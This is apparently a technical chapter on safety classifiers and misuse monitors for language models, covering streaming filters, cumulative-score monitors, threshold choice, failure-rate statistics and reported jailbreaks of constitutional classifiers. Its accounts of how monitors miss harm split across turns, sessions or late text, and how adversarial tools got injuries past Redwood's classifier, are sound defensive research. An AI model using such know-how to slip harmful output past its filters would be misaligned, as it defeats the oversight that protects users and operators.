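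The rules a classifier enforces can affect refusals more than its design does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic chose to do this because it believed the model could greatly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions switched models for any reason.

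The developers then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology queries then caused about 85% fewer switches in the company's tests. The new version still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

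### Evidence from outside the developer

Anthropic ran all the tests comparing its four systems, although it recruited many of the attackers from outside the company. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of failures found in a reward programme therefore depends on who takes part and what tools they have.

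In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI classifier. The announcement identified Anthropic's system by the 3,700 hours of attacks it had withstood, which suggests that the version tested was the one in the 2025 demonstration. The result shows that a program can find a weakness that thousands of hours of human attacks missed, but we can't infer from it how well the final system would resist the method.

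Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is the developer's account of their opinion and includes no figures.

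The programmer Simon Willison criticised the 2025 test for focusing on universal jailbreaks, because a method that gets answers to only some forbidden questions could still reveal an important weakness. The later definition of a serious failure partly addresses this objection by counting any method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, though it still excludes one that gets answers to exactly five.

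Other developers have published less about what their classifiers read. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the safety reports published with its models. These describe a cascade that first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) describes a different kind of filter, a reasoning model that applies a written policy directly. The report acknowledges that this model can be slow and expensive, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI reports safer behaviour when danger emerges from the broader context rather than from an explicit request. That result concerns the model's own responses, so it doesn't show how much context a separate filter needs.

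### Harm spread over several answers

An exchange classifier can still miss harm if it reads only the latest request and answer. The four sentences about Marta could come from four different answers, and each exchange might look harmless. In that case, the filter has to read the whole conversation, or even several.

One approach gives each turn a score and keeps a running total. A standard version, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), uses the formula

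Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the score of the latest turn and k is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.4 and a limit of 1, three turns that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 bring the total to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, so the third sets off the alarm. But if each turn scores 0.2, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

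*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on 6,000 conversations with six models. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those, or 12%. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474, or 15%. Conversations with an alarm were therefore slightly less likely than average to contain a successful attack (37%, compared with 42% of all conversations). Some of the other conversations may have contained failed attacks, which a monitor would be right to flag, but it still missed 88% of the successful ones. CUSUM detects a change quickly only if harmful conversations receive higher scores than harmless ones, and in this test the individual requests looked polite throughout.

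A monitor can reread the whole conversation with a language model instead of adding up scores. A fair test of this must also consider when the monitor raises its alarm. If any alarm during a harmful conversation counts as a success, a monitor can do well by flagging harmless early messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts an alarm as a success only if it comes after evidence of harm appears in the conversation and before the harmful act is carried out. The benchmark also includes conversations in which every second request is unrelated to the attack, so a monitor that reads only the last few messages may never read enough of the plan at once.

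Attackers can also divide a task among several sessions or accounts. Comparing every session with every other would be far too expensive, since a million sessions form about 500 billion pairs. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a cascade that avoids this:

1. The system converts each cybersecurity request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the most similar group of earlier requests.
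2. It keeps a record of suspicious activity for each group.
3. If the request or its group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the group's most suspicious transcripts and a summary of the rest.
4. The model decides whether the evidence comes from one session or from several that form a common pattern.

According to the instructions to the model, this policy can block legitimate security work. Several employees who test the same company's network might well look like one coordinated attack. The method also requires the operator to store conversations and link them across users. If the first step puts related requests into different groups, the language model will never receive them together.

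Reading more text can't resolve every case. Anthropic explains in *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* (2026) that a legitimate test of a company's defences may involve the same actions as a real attack. The two differ in who does the work and whether the company has authorised it. If a share h of the people who send identical text intend harm, any filter that sees only the text must be wrong in at least a share min(h, 1 − h) of those cases. To do better, the operator needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity or permission. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block this kind of work until it has better ways to give access only to trusted users.

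## Stopping an answer while it is being written

More context helps a classifier only if the result arrives in time to act on it. An operator can hold back the whole answer until a filter has checked it, or show the answer as the model writes it and let a streaming classifier stop it if harm appears. A streaming classifier has to classify the start of an answer before seeing later text that may change its meaning, and the user may already have read part of the answer by the time the classifier stops it.

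### Waiting for the check or showing text at once

If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the operator holds back a 600-token answer until it has been checked, the user waits 12 seconds plus the time for the check. Showing the answer as the model writes it creates what *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls an exposure window, in which the user may see harmful text before the filter reacts.

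A buffer reduces the harmful text a user sees but delays the answer. The system displays each token only after the model has written b more. If the filter stops the answer d tokens after the harm begins, the user sees d − b harmful tokens, or none if b is at least as large as d. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 50 tokens delays the answer by one second. The user then sees no harmful tokens if the filter reacts after 30 tokens, and 30 if it reacts after 80. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer for the most serious kinds of harm. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a buffer that holds each sentence until it passes the filter. It argues that decisions about single tokens are unstable because a fragment of a sentence often has no clear meaning.

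Streaming also limits generate-and-test. Once a user has read half of a draft, the system can't discard it and sample another without the user noticing. It can only stop, replace the rest with a refusal, or let the answer finish and send it for review. A false alarm therefore deprives the user of a good answer, and a filter that checks the answer after every token has many chances to raise one. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, it interrupts about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

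### The point of onset

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming filter as a model that reads the request and the answer so far, labels each new token safe or unsafe, and blocks the answer at the first unsafe label. The filter has no access to later tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could be followed by a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

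Later words can also reverse the meaning of earlier ones:

> You can clear the drain with bleach followed by ammonia, according to a video that put three viewers in hospital.

The whole sentence warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas. If a filter stops the answer after "ammonia", the user sees only the dangerous half.

Judging whether a filter stopped an answer in time requires knowing where the harm began. *HaloGuard 2.0* defines the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is at the start of the procedure. Similarly, an answer that begins by declining but then explains the method becomes unsafe where the explanation starts.

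### Why labels for whole answers mislead a streaming classifier

Most training data has one label for each complete answer, but a streaming classifier must judge answers that are still unfinished. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless beginning, only one of which later turns harmful. If the classifier is trained to predict the final label at every token, the same beginning is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other.

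The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log q for a harmful example and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one, where q is the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm. When a harmful and a harmless example share a beginning, their losses on it add up to −log q − log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 1/2. Training therefore pushes the estimate for a harmless beginning up to 50%.

Another shortcut is to take a classifier trained on complete answers and run it on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It passed 93% of benign answers when run on the whole text, but only 63% when run after every token.

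### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues kept the labels for whole exchanges when they trained the activation probe described in the previous section, but changed how training uses them. The first change is to average the probe's scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · Σ zₜ₋ₖ, for k = 0 to M − 1

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, given as the log-odds of harm, and M is 16. If the scores are steady at −3, a single score of +20 raises the average only to about −1.6, which still means "probably harmless". But averaging also delays detection. If the text becomes harmful and every score rises from −3 to +3, the average doesn't become positive until the ninth harmful token. In live use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into one running value, so the system doesn't have to store the last 16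 scores.

The second change gives each position a weight in the loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ converts log-odds into a probability, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring positions.

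Suppose an exchange has three positions with average scores of −4, −2 and 3. Their weights are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.07, because the high score is right and the low scores before it have little weight. With equal weights the loss would be 2.06, and training would raise the early scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.06 for equal weights. This heavy penalty for one confident false alarm suits streaming, where one alarm ends the answer. Scoring every position low doesn't avoid the loss, because the weights always add up to one.

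On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, each change reduced the share of attacks the probe missed, and the two together reduced it most. The best probe missed about 1.4%. But Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful text, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. The result shows that the probe detects harmful exchanges, but not how much harmful text a user would have seen.

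### Labelling single tokens

Li, Sheng and colleagues instead labelled individual tokens. Their dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign, and the researchers kept only answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole answer. In each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" as benign. This method is crude because it would label "garage" as harmful in a sentence about hiding a stolen bicycle in a garage.

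They trained a classifier, the streaming content monitor, with three losses. One covers the token labels and another covers the label for the whole answer, which the model predicts at the last token. The third makes the two agree, using the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token:

−log(1 − h + h · m)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest probability of harm predicted for any token. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28. Raising m to 0.9 brings it to 0.91 and lowers the loss. The token predictions are thus trained with information about the complete answer. In use, the monitor ignores the prediction for the whole answer and stops the model at the kth token it classifies as harmful.

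| Classifier with 7 billion parameters | Benign answers passed | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole answers, reads the whole answer | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Trained on whole answers, runs after every token | 63.2% | 98.4% |
| Streaming content monitor | 97.7% | 97.2% |

The monitor caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their tokens, and stopped after 18% on average. The harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a typical user would still see about 75 words. Both percentages are counted from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. FineHarm's harmful words are spread fairly evenly, which suggests that many of its answers turn harmful early. If the harm began 60% of the way through an answer, a monitor could stop after 18% only by predicting it.

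The operator can adjust k. When Li, Sheng and colleagues increased k, the share of correct alarms rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. The count of flags never resets, so long answers accumulate false flags. If the monitor wrongly flags one token in 200, a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens gets ten flags on average.

### Sampling continuations to find the first unsafe token

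Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, learns from labels that mark where each answer becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team produced them:

1. Take a training answer that is unsafe as a whole, and cut it off after each token in turn.
2. Have several language models write continuations of each beginning.
3. Have a classifier for complete answers judge the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the beginning is a candidate.
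4. Ask a larger model whether the beginning is already unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
5. Mark the first token at which both tests agree, and label it and everything after it unsafe.

The fourth step is needed because a dangerous request can lead a model to write a harmful continuation even after a harmless beginning. The team chose the 85% threshold because it matched human labels well.

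The report compares this classifier with versions that read complete answers, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful answers caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The example filter in the first section has a precision of 64% (80 of its 125 rejections were correct), a recall of 80% and an F1 of 71%. On English answers, the streaming versions of Qwen3Guard scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than the versions that read the whole text. The loss is small, but most test sets of this kind contain few answers that turn harmful late.

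Kavumba and colleagues trained a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict the average harmfulness of the likely continuations of an unfinished answer, so it can stop the answer before anything harmful appears. For each beginning, they drew 16 continuations from four models, scored them with a Qwen3Guard classifier and used the average score as the training target. StreamGuard resembles the look-ahead methods for formal rules, which estimate the chance that an unfinished text will turn out valid.

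They tested both approaches on 813 unsafe answers. A stop counted as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence:

| Classifier with 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

StreamGuard achieved this without stopping more harmless answers. On a separate set of safe answers to risky-sounding requests, it flagged 4.5%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst continuation instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time but flagged 6.8% of the safe ones.

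In 91% of the 813 answers, though, the first sentence was already unsafe. A classifier could do well on this test by recognising a dangerous request and flagging the answer immediately, without learning to detect when an answer becomes unsafe partway through.

### Testing whether the classifier reads the answer

*HaloGuard 2.0* found this problem in its own classifier. Its first training set had 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. Only 2.2% of the unsafe answers had any safe text before the unsafe text began, so the classifier could get most labels right by judging the request.

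To detect this, Astroware AI, the company behind HaloGuard, built 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one request and two answers, one that stays safe and one that turns harmful partway through. The first version of the classifier gave these results:

| Answers on which the classifier raised an alarm | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
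| Only the safe one | 0% |

The classifier gave both answers the same verdict in about 86% of pairs. When it flagged an unsafe answer, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the unsafe content began. The report also treats the zero in the last row as a sign that the classifier relied on the request, but a perfect classifier would get a zero there too. The identical verdicts and early alarms are better evidence that it relied on the request.

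Astroware's first attempts to fix this failed. Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe halved the false rejection rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. In another attempt, one model wrote the safe answers and another wrote the unsafe ones. Accuracy on the matched pairs jumped to 88%, but the average F1 on ordinary test sets rose by only 0.16 points, probably because the classifier had learned to recognise the two models' writing styles.

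The final retraining used 106,043 new answers. Every safe answer had an unsafe counterpart to the same request, written by the same model. About half of the unsafe answers began with safe text. The generator wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the exact point where the harmful text began was known. Astroware trained a copy of the classifier on these answers, then averaged its parameters with those of the original. The average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The false acceptance rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%, and the false rejection rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%.

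The gain may be smaller on new data because Astroware chose the new training examples partly by studying the classifier's mistakes on the same six test sets, although it excluded the test answers. It also chose the stopping thresholds on these sets, but this had little effect, since choosing them on one half and testing on the other still gave 83.3.

Averaging the two models also weakened the detection of harm that begins partway through an answer, which the retraining was meant to teach. In an earlier round, the retrained model alone had a recall of 72.6% for such harm, and the equal average had 47.6%. *HaloGuard 2.0* doesn't report how the released version does on the matched pairs. An operator who cares about this kind of harm should test the released version on such pairs before relying on the F1 score.

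### Turning scores into a decision

HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer in either of two cases:

- One token has a score of at least 0.975.
- Two tokens in a row both have scores of at least 0.70.

Once the rule has stopped an answer, later low scores can't reverse the decision. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

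The second token's score exceeds 0.70, but it is below 0.975 and the neighbouring scores are low, so the answer continues. The fifth token's score also exceeds 0.70, and the sixth confirms it, so the system stops there. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at the second token. A rule that required the average score of four tokens to reach 0.70 would not have stopped it, because the highest such average is 0.64.

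The higher threshold is for very short answers. If someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, the answer "Yes" is dangerous and may be a single token. A rule that needs several high scores cannot stop a one-token answer. Dangerous answers this short are rare in most test sets, so a filter can miss them and still have a high average score. Qwen3Guard-Stream always requires two consecutive flags, and the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 requires three.

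### How early the signal appears

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much of an answer a classifier needs. They collected 41,944 answers from seven openly available models to about 6,000 requests. About half of the requests were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% of all requests got a harmful answer from any of the models, and 3.5% of those got one from all seven. A filter that rejects every suspicious request would therefore block mostly safe answers.

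Five classifiers trained on complete answers were tested on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each answer. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would give about 0.036, the share of harmful answers. The best classifier, based on Llama Guard 3, reached 0.05 with the request alone, 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it. With 30% of the answer, all five reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on complete answers.

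This is compatible with the finding that classifiers trained on whole answers do badly on unfinished ones, because the two studies measured different things. Mishra and colleagues tested whether harmful answers rank above harmless ones at a fixed point. Li, Sheng and colleagues ran their classifier after every token, so a few false alarms anywhere could end a harmless answer. A classifier can therefore rank answers well at each point and still interrupt too many harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues did not run a complete stopping system, so their results don't establish how many safe answers one would block or how much harmful text it would let through.

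How much the start of an answer reveals probably also depends on the kind of harm. If a request is clearly malicious, the first few words often show whether the model is refusing or complying. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, but note that an attacker could ask for a harmless introduction before the harmful part.

### Faults that appear too late

Some global faults have no early signal. The table shows when a streaming filter with perfect judgement and complete memory could first be certain of a fault, and what the user would have read by then without a buffer.

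| Fault | First certain at | Already shown |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden phrase | Its last word | The rest of the phrase |
| Four recommendations instead of three | The fourth recommendation | The first three |
| Two recommendations instead of three | The end | Everything |
| A missing safety warning | The end | Everything |
| A contradiction | The last of the conflicting statements | The earlier statements |
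| Harm from combined details | The detail that completes the picture | All the other details |

A short buffer solves only the first case. For the note about Marta, the buffer would have to hold everything from the mention of her workplace to the mention of the spare key, which is nearly the whole text. In the long stories of ConStory-Bench, a reader would typically have seen thousands of words before the second of two contradictory statements appeared.

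Stopping an answer partway can even make a contradiction harder to notice. If the filter cuts off the pottery notice after the start time and length but before the hall's closing time, readers never see the one fact that would reveal the problem.

Real streaming classifiers can also read only a limited amount of text at once. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window at the start and another at the end, so it can't compare the two ends even when the answer is complete.

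If a rule concerns omissions, consistency or the combined effect of details, and breaking it would matter, an operator needs to hold back the answer until the whole text has been checked. A check after the answer has appeared can still trigger a correction or a review, but the user may already have acted on the text. Holding back the answer causes little inconvenience when the output goes into a file, an email or another program, because nobody is reading it as the model writes.

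A streaming classifier is useful even when the user sees only the finished answer, because it can stop bad drafts early. Suppose half of all drafts fail, and the classifier stops each of these after 30% of its length. The system then writes an average of 1.3 drafts' worth of text for each accepted draft, instead of 2. A false alarm wastes only part of a draft, since the system can sample another before the user has read anything.

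## Setting the threshold and measuring what gets through

If a false alarm only means generating another draft, an operator can set a very strict threshold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how strict the threshold can be in an early experiment, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The filter was meant to stop every sentence in which somebody gets hurt. The models were far weaker than today's, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the methods for choosing the threshold and counting failures still apply.

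The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. Death, illness, and news that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed all counted as injuries. A language model wrote the new sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters read all four sentences and estimated the chance of an injury. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the system sampled another sentence. After 100 failures, it returned nothing.

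### Choosing a threshold by comparing quality

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the strictest threshold that didn't make the stories worse. They found it in four steps:

1. The language model wrote pairs of continuations for the same beginning, without any filter.
2. Contractors chose the better continuation in each pair. A tie counted as half a win for each.
3. For every possible threshold, a program kept the continuations that the classifier would have accepted and calculated how often they had won. If the classifier accepted none for some beginning, that counted as a loss.
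4. The researchers took the lowest threshold at which the win rate was still reliably above 48%. A rate of 50% would mean that filtering had no effect on quality.

One set of human judgements was therefore enough for every threshold and every version of the classifier. With the final version's threshold of 0.18%, the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave a higher chance of injury.

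The researchers then ran the whole system on 5,000 new beginnings and compared its sentences with unfiltered ones. The filtered sentences won 49.4% of these comparisons, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, so there was no measurable loss of quality. But all four versions of the classifier scored slightly below 50%, which suggests a very small loss.

The final classifier refused 24.5% of harmless texts. During sampling, the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of all proposed sentences. The second figure is higher because difficult beginnings need many proposals before one is accepted. Suppose that 90% of beginnings have an acceptance rate of 85%, and the other 10% have an acceptance rate of 10%. The filter rejects 22.5% of first proposals. But the system needs an average of about 2.06 proposals to get one accepted for each beginning, so it rejects 51% of all proposals.

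Such a strict threshold suits stories because many sentences can continue a story equally well. A factual question may have only a few good answers, and a filter that rejects a quarter of harmless text might reject all of them. Ziegler and colleagues say their result needs testing on other tasks.

### Confidence limits for rare failures

People had labelled 2,447 of the 100,033 texts in the test set as injurious, and the final classifier missed two of these, or 0.08%. With so few misses, chance has a large effect on the result, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.01% to 0.30%. If the true rate were 0.30%, a test of this size would still produce two or fewer misses about 2.5% of the time.

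The miss rate is a false acceptance rate. Readers encounter only accepted texts, and the injurious share of those is one minus the precision ceiling, or

b · f / (b · f + (1 − b) · (1 − r))

where b is the share of injurious texts before filtering, f is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate. With b = 2.4%, f = 0.08% and r = 24.5%, about 27 accepted texts per million are injurious, compared with about 24,000 per million without the filter. At the upper limit for f, the figure is about 100 per million. It also depends on the material. If 10% of the unfiltered texts were injurious and the error rates stayed the same, about 120 accepted texts per million would be.

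A test may also find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. The table extends this rule to small numbers of misses. Each limit is the miss rate at which a test would find that many misses or fewer only 5% of the time.

| Misses | Upper limit for n trials | For 1,000 trials |
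|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.78% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05% |

These limits are one-sided. Redwood's two misses give 0.26% by this rule, slightly less than the 0.30% at the top of the two-sided interval.

To show that fewer than one released text in a million is injurious, people would have to read about three million released texts without finding an injury. Comparing filters also requires many labelled texts. Redwood's four versions missed only two or three texts each, too few to show which version is best. A researcher would need roughly 60,000 injurious texts for each filter to distinguish reliably between miss rates of 0.08% and 0.04%. Finding that many at Redwood's base rate would require labelling about 2.4 million texts.

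The limits also assume that the labels are right. If people had overlooked an injury in one of every 10,000 texts they labelled harmless, about ten injurious texts would be missing from the count, and any of those that the classifier accepted would be further misses. Two people therefore labelled each test text, and a third settled the 391 disagreements.

The trials must also be independent. If the filter treats all texts from one template alike, a thousand planted contradictions made from 50 templates provide little more information than one from each template would.

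### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests find few rare failures, so Redwood also paid people to search for them. The researchers trained the classifier on the failures found and repeated the attack, a method called adversarial training. There were three rounds:

- Contractors wrote injurious texts that the classifier scored as harmless.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these texts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier.
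- Contractors edited injurious texts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But they could still find failures, and the training made no detectable difference on the random test set.

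The remaining failures tended to involve implied injury. In one, a character dies and meets her mother in the afterlife, and the new sentence adds that her father is there too, implying that he has died. One of the researchers rated ten failures for each classifier without knowing which classifier they came from, and the ones that got past later versions seemed less severe. The labellers of the test texts were mistakenly given no "Unsure" option, so they labelled many borderline cases as injuries, which may be part of the reason.

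The random test set shows a similar pattern. The four classifiers missed four different texts between them, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious. In that text, a speaker says "I won't die forgotten", and the new sentence is:

> She sighed. "Not like Alex.

The new sentence doesn't mention death, so the reader has to connect it with the earlier remark. The classifier received both sentences and still failed to detect the connection. To catch such faults, a filter needs both enough text and the ability to interpret it.

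Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), published a few months after the first results, is much more critical. The team had hoped for a system with no known failures and fell well short, and Ziegler regrets that the original announcement was too positive. After the paper, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, so it passed even the very strict threshold.

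Further tests suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged over 99% of held-out tool-made examples harmless, although most examples of this kind contained an injury. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the particular attack. The contractors were also told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases and the classifier got little practice with severe ones. Ziegler recommends rewarding people for finding the worst failures and retraining after many small batches.

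The classifier was small and its training was far from ideal, so the reassessment doesn't treat the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails. The results do show why an operator needs to report random tests and deliberate searches separately. At 27 failures per million, someone reading accepted texts at random would find one failure in about 37,000 texts, while a person with the right tool needed less than half an hour to find one.

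### Testing for faults by distance

A random sample is an even less efficient way to test for global faults, because someone has to read each draft in full. An operator can plant faults instead, as Ahuja and colleagues did for FlawedFictions, but must make sure that the filter can't detect them from local clues. The following procedure does this:

1. **Collect sound drafts.** Take them from the model that the filter will guard, at several lengths, and have people confirm that they are sound.
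2. **Write two versions of two statements.** In the earlier clinic notices, these are the opening days and the quietest day.
3. **Make all four combinations.** Two are sound and two are contradictory. Every sentence appears once in a sound draft and once in a faulty one, so the local quality is equal and the splicing argument applies.
4. **Vary the distance.** Keep the later statement in place and move the earlier one, so that the length of the draft stays the same. Then repeat the test with longer drafts.
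5. **Swap longer passages.** Join the first half of one sound draft to the second half of another, choosing drafts that disagree about a fact. As a control, make similar joins between drafts that agree.

The controls matter because any insertion or join can look odd, so a judge may report an error where none was planted. In the test with planted errors described earlier, the judge that Wan and Chen used reported all 120 contradictions. As controls, they also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other. The judge reported 6 of these as the type of contradiction being tested, and 19 as an error of some type, mostly a change of style caused by the insertion.

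The operator can also check the finished test set with a classifier that reads only a few sentences at a time. If the classifier can separate the faulty drafts from the sound ones, the test contains local clues, and the operator should rewrite the inserted text. The matched pairs for HaloGuard 2.0 serve a similar purpose.

Some test conflicts should involve three or more statements, because a filter that compares pairs can catch every two-statement conflict and still miss these. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) has a suitable design. It hides 15 conflicting memos among 700, and no conflict is visible in a single memo. In one example, one memo names Ms. Lee as the teacher of a course, another assigns her Monday at 9 a.m., and a third assigns that course's teacher Friday at 2 p.m. The collection also includes paraphrases and closely related claims that are consistent, so searching for similar wording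 isn't enough to find the conflicts.

The contradicted statements should also vary in importance. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which tests models on sets of retrieved documents, reports that most models detected conflicts between important statements more easily than those between minor ones. A test that contradicts only the main point of each draft would therefore make the filter look better than it is.

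### Reporting misses by distance and length

Distance doesn't affect every model in the same way. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) found no clear trend in accuracy as the distance between two facts needed for an answer grew to 9,000 tokens. Wan and Chen's main judge was also unaffected. But a weaker judge they tried earlier detected 93% of the planted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words and only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. An operator therefore has to measure the effect on the filter in use.

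The results belong in a table with separate rows for distance and separate columns for length, because long distances occur only in long drafts. These made-up miss rates show why:

| Distance between the statements | Drafts of 2,000 words | Drafts of 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 2% | 4% |
| About 1,000 words | 8% | 14% |
| About 5,000 words | not possible | 46% |

The average of the five results is about 15%, but this depends on how many tests the operator ran at each distance. If 10% of the contradictions in real drafts of 10,000 words span under 100 words, 20% span about 1,000 words and 70% span about 5,000 words, the filter misses 35% of them (0.1 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% + 0.7 × 46%). The operator can base the test distances on those that Li and colleagues measured in ConStory-Bench, which were often a quarter to a third of the story.

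Wan and Chen's judge caught all ten contradictions at every combination of length and position, but with only ten trials per combination, the exact 95% upper limit for each miss rate is 26%. If all 120 trials count as independent, the limit for the overall miss rate is about 2.5%. The ten contradictions in each combination came from only two stories, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. An operator who wants to show a miss rate below 1% at one distance needs about 300 independent trials there without a miss.

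Counting faulty drafts is also safer than counting reported errors. Wan and Chen's judge reported each planted contradiction as about four types of error on average, so the number of reports can greatly overstate the number of faults.

Wan and Chen point out that the statements they planted were explicit and conspicuous, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well subtle, naturally arising contradictions are caught. To measure that, people have to read a sample of real drafts.

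### Measuring again after resampling or a change of model

A test on single drafts can give the wrong failure rate for a system that resamples. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of drafts for one request and 10% for another. If an operator draws 100 drafts for each, about 90 pass for the first request and 10 for the second. But the live system keeps sampling until a draft passes, so it releases about as many drafts for the second request as for the first. If requests with low acceptance rates also produce more undetected faults, the single-draft test underestimates the system's failure rate.

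Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each test text by 1 divided by the acceptance rate for its beginning, which they estimated from 100 further samples. The weighted failure rate of the final system was 22 per million (95% interval 0 to 56), close to the simple estimate of 27. They warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test may have missed a few failures that would have had large weights.

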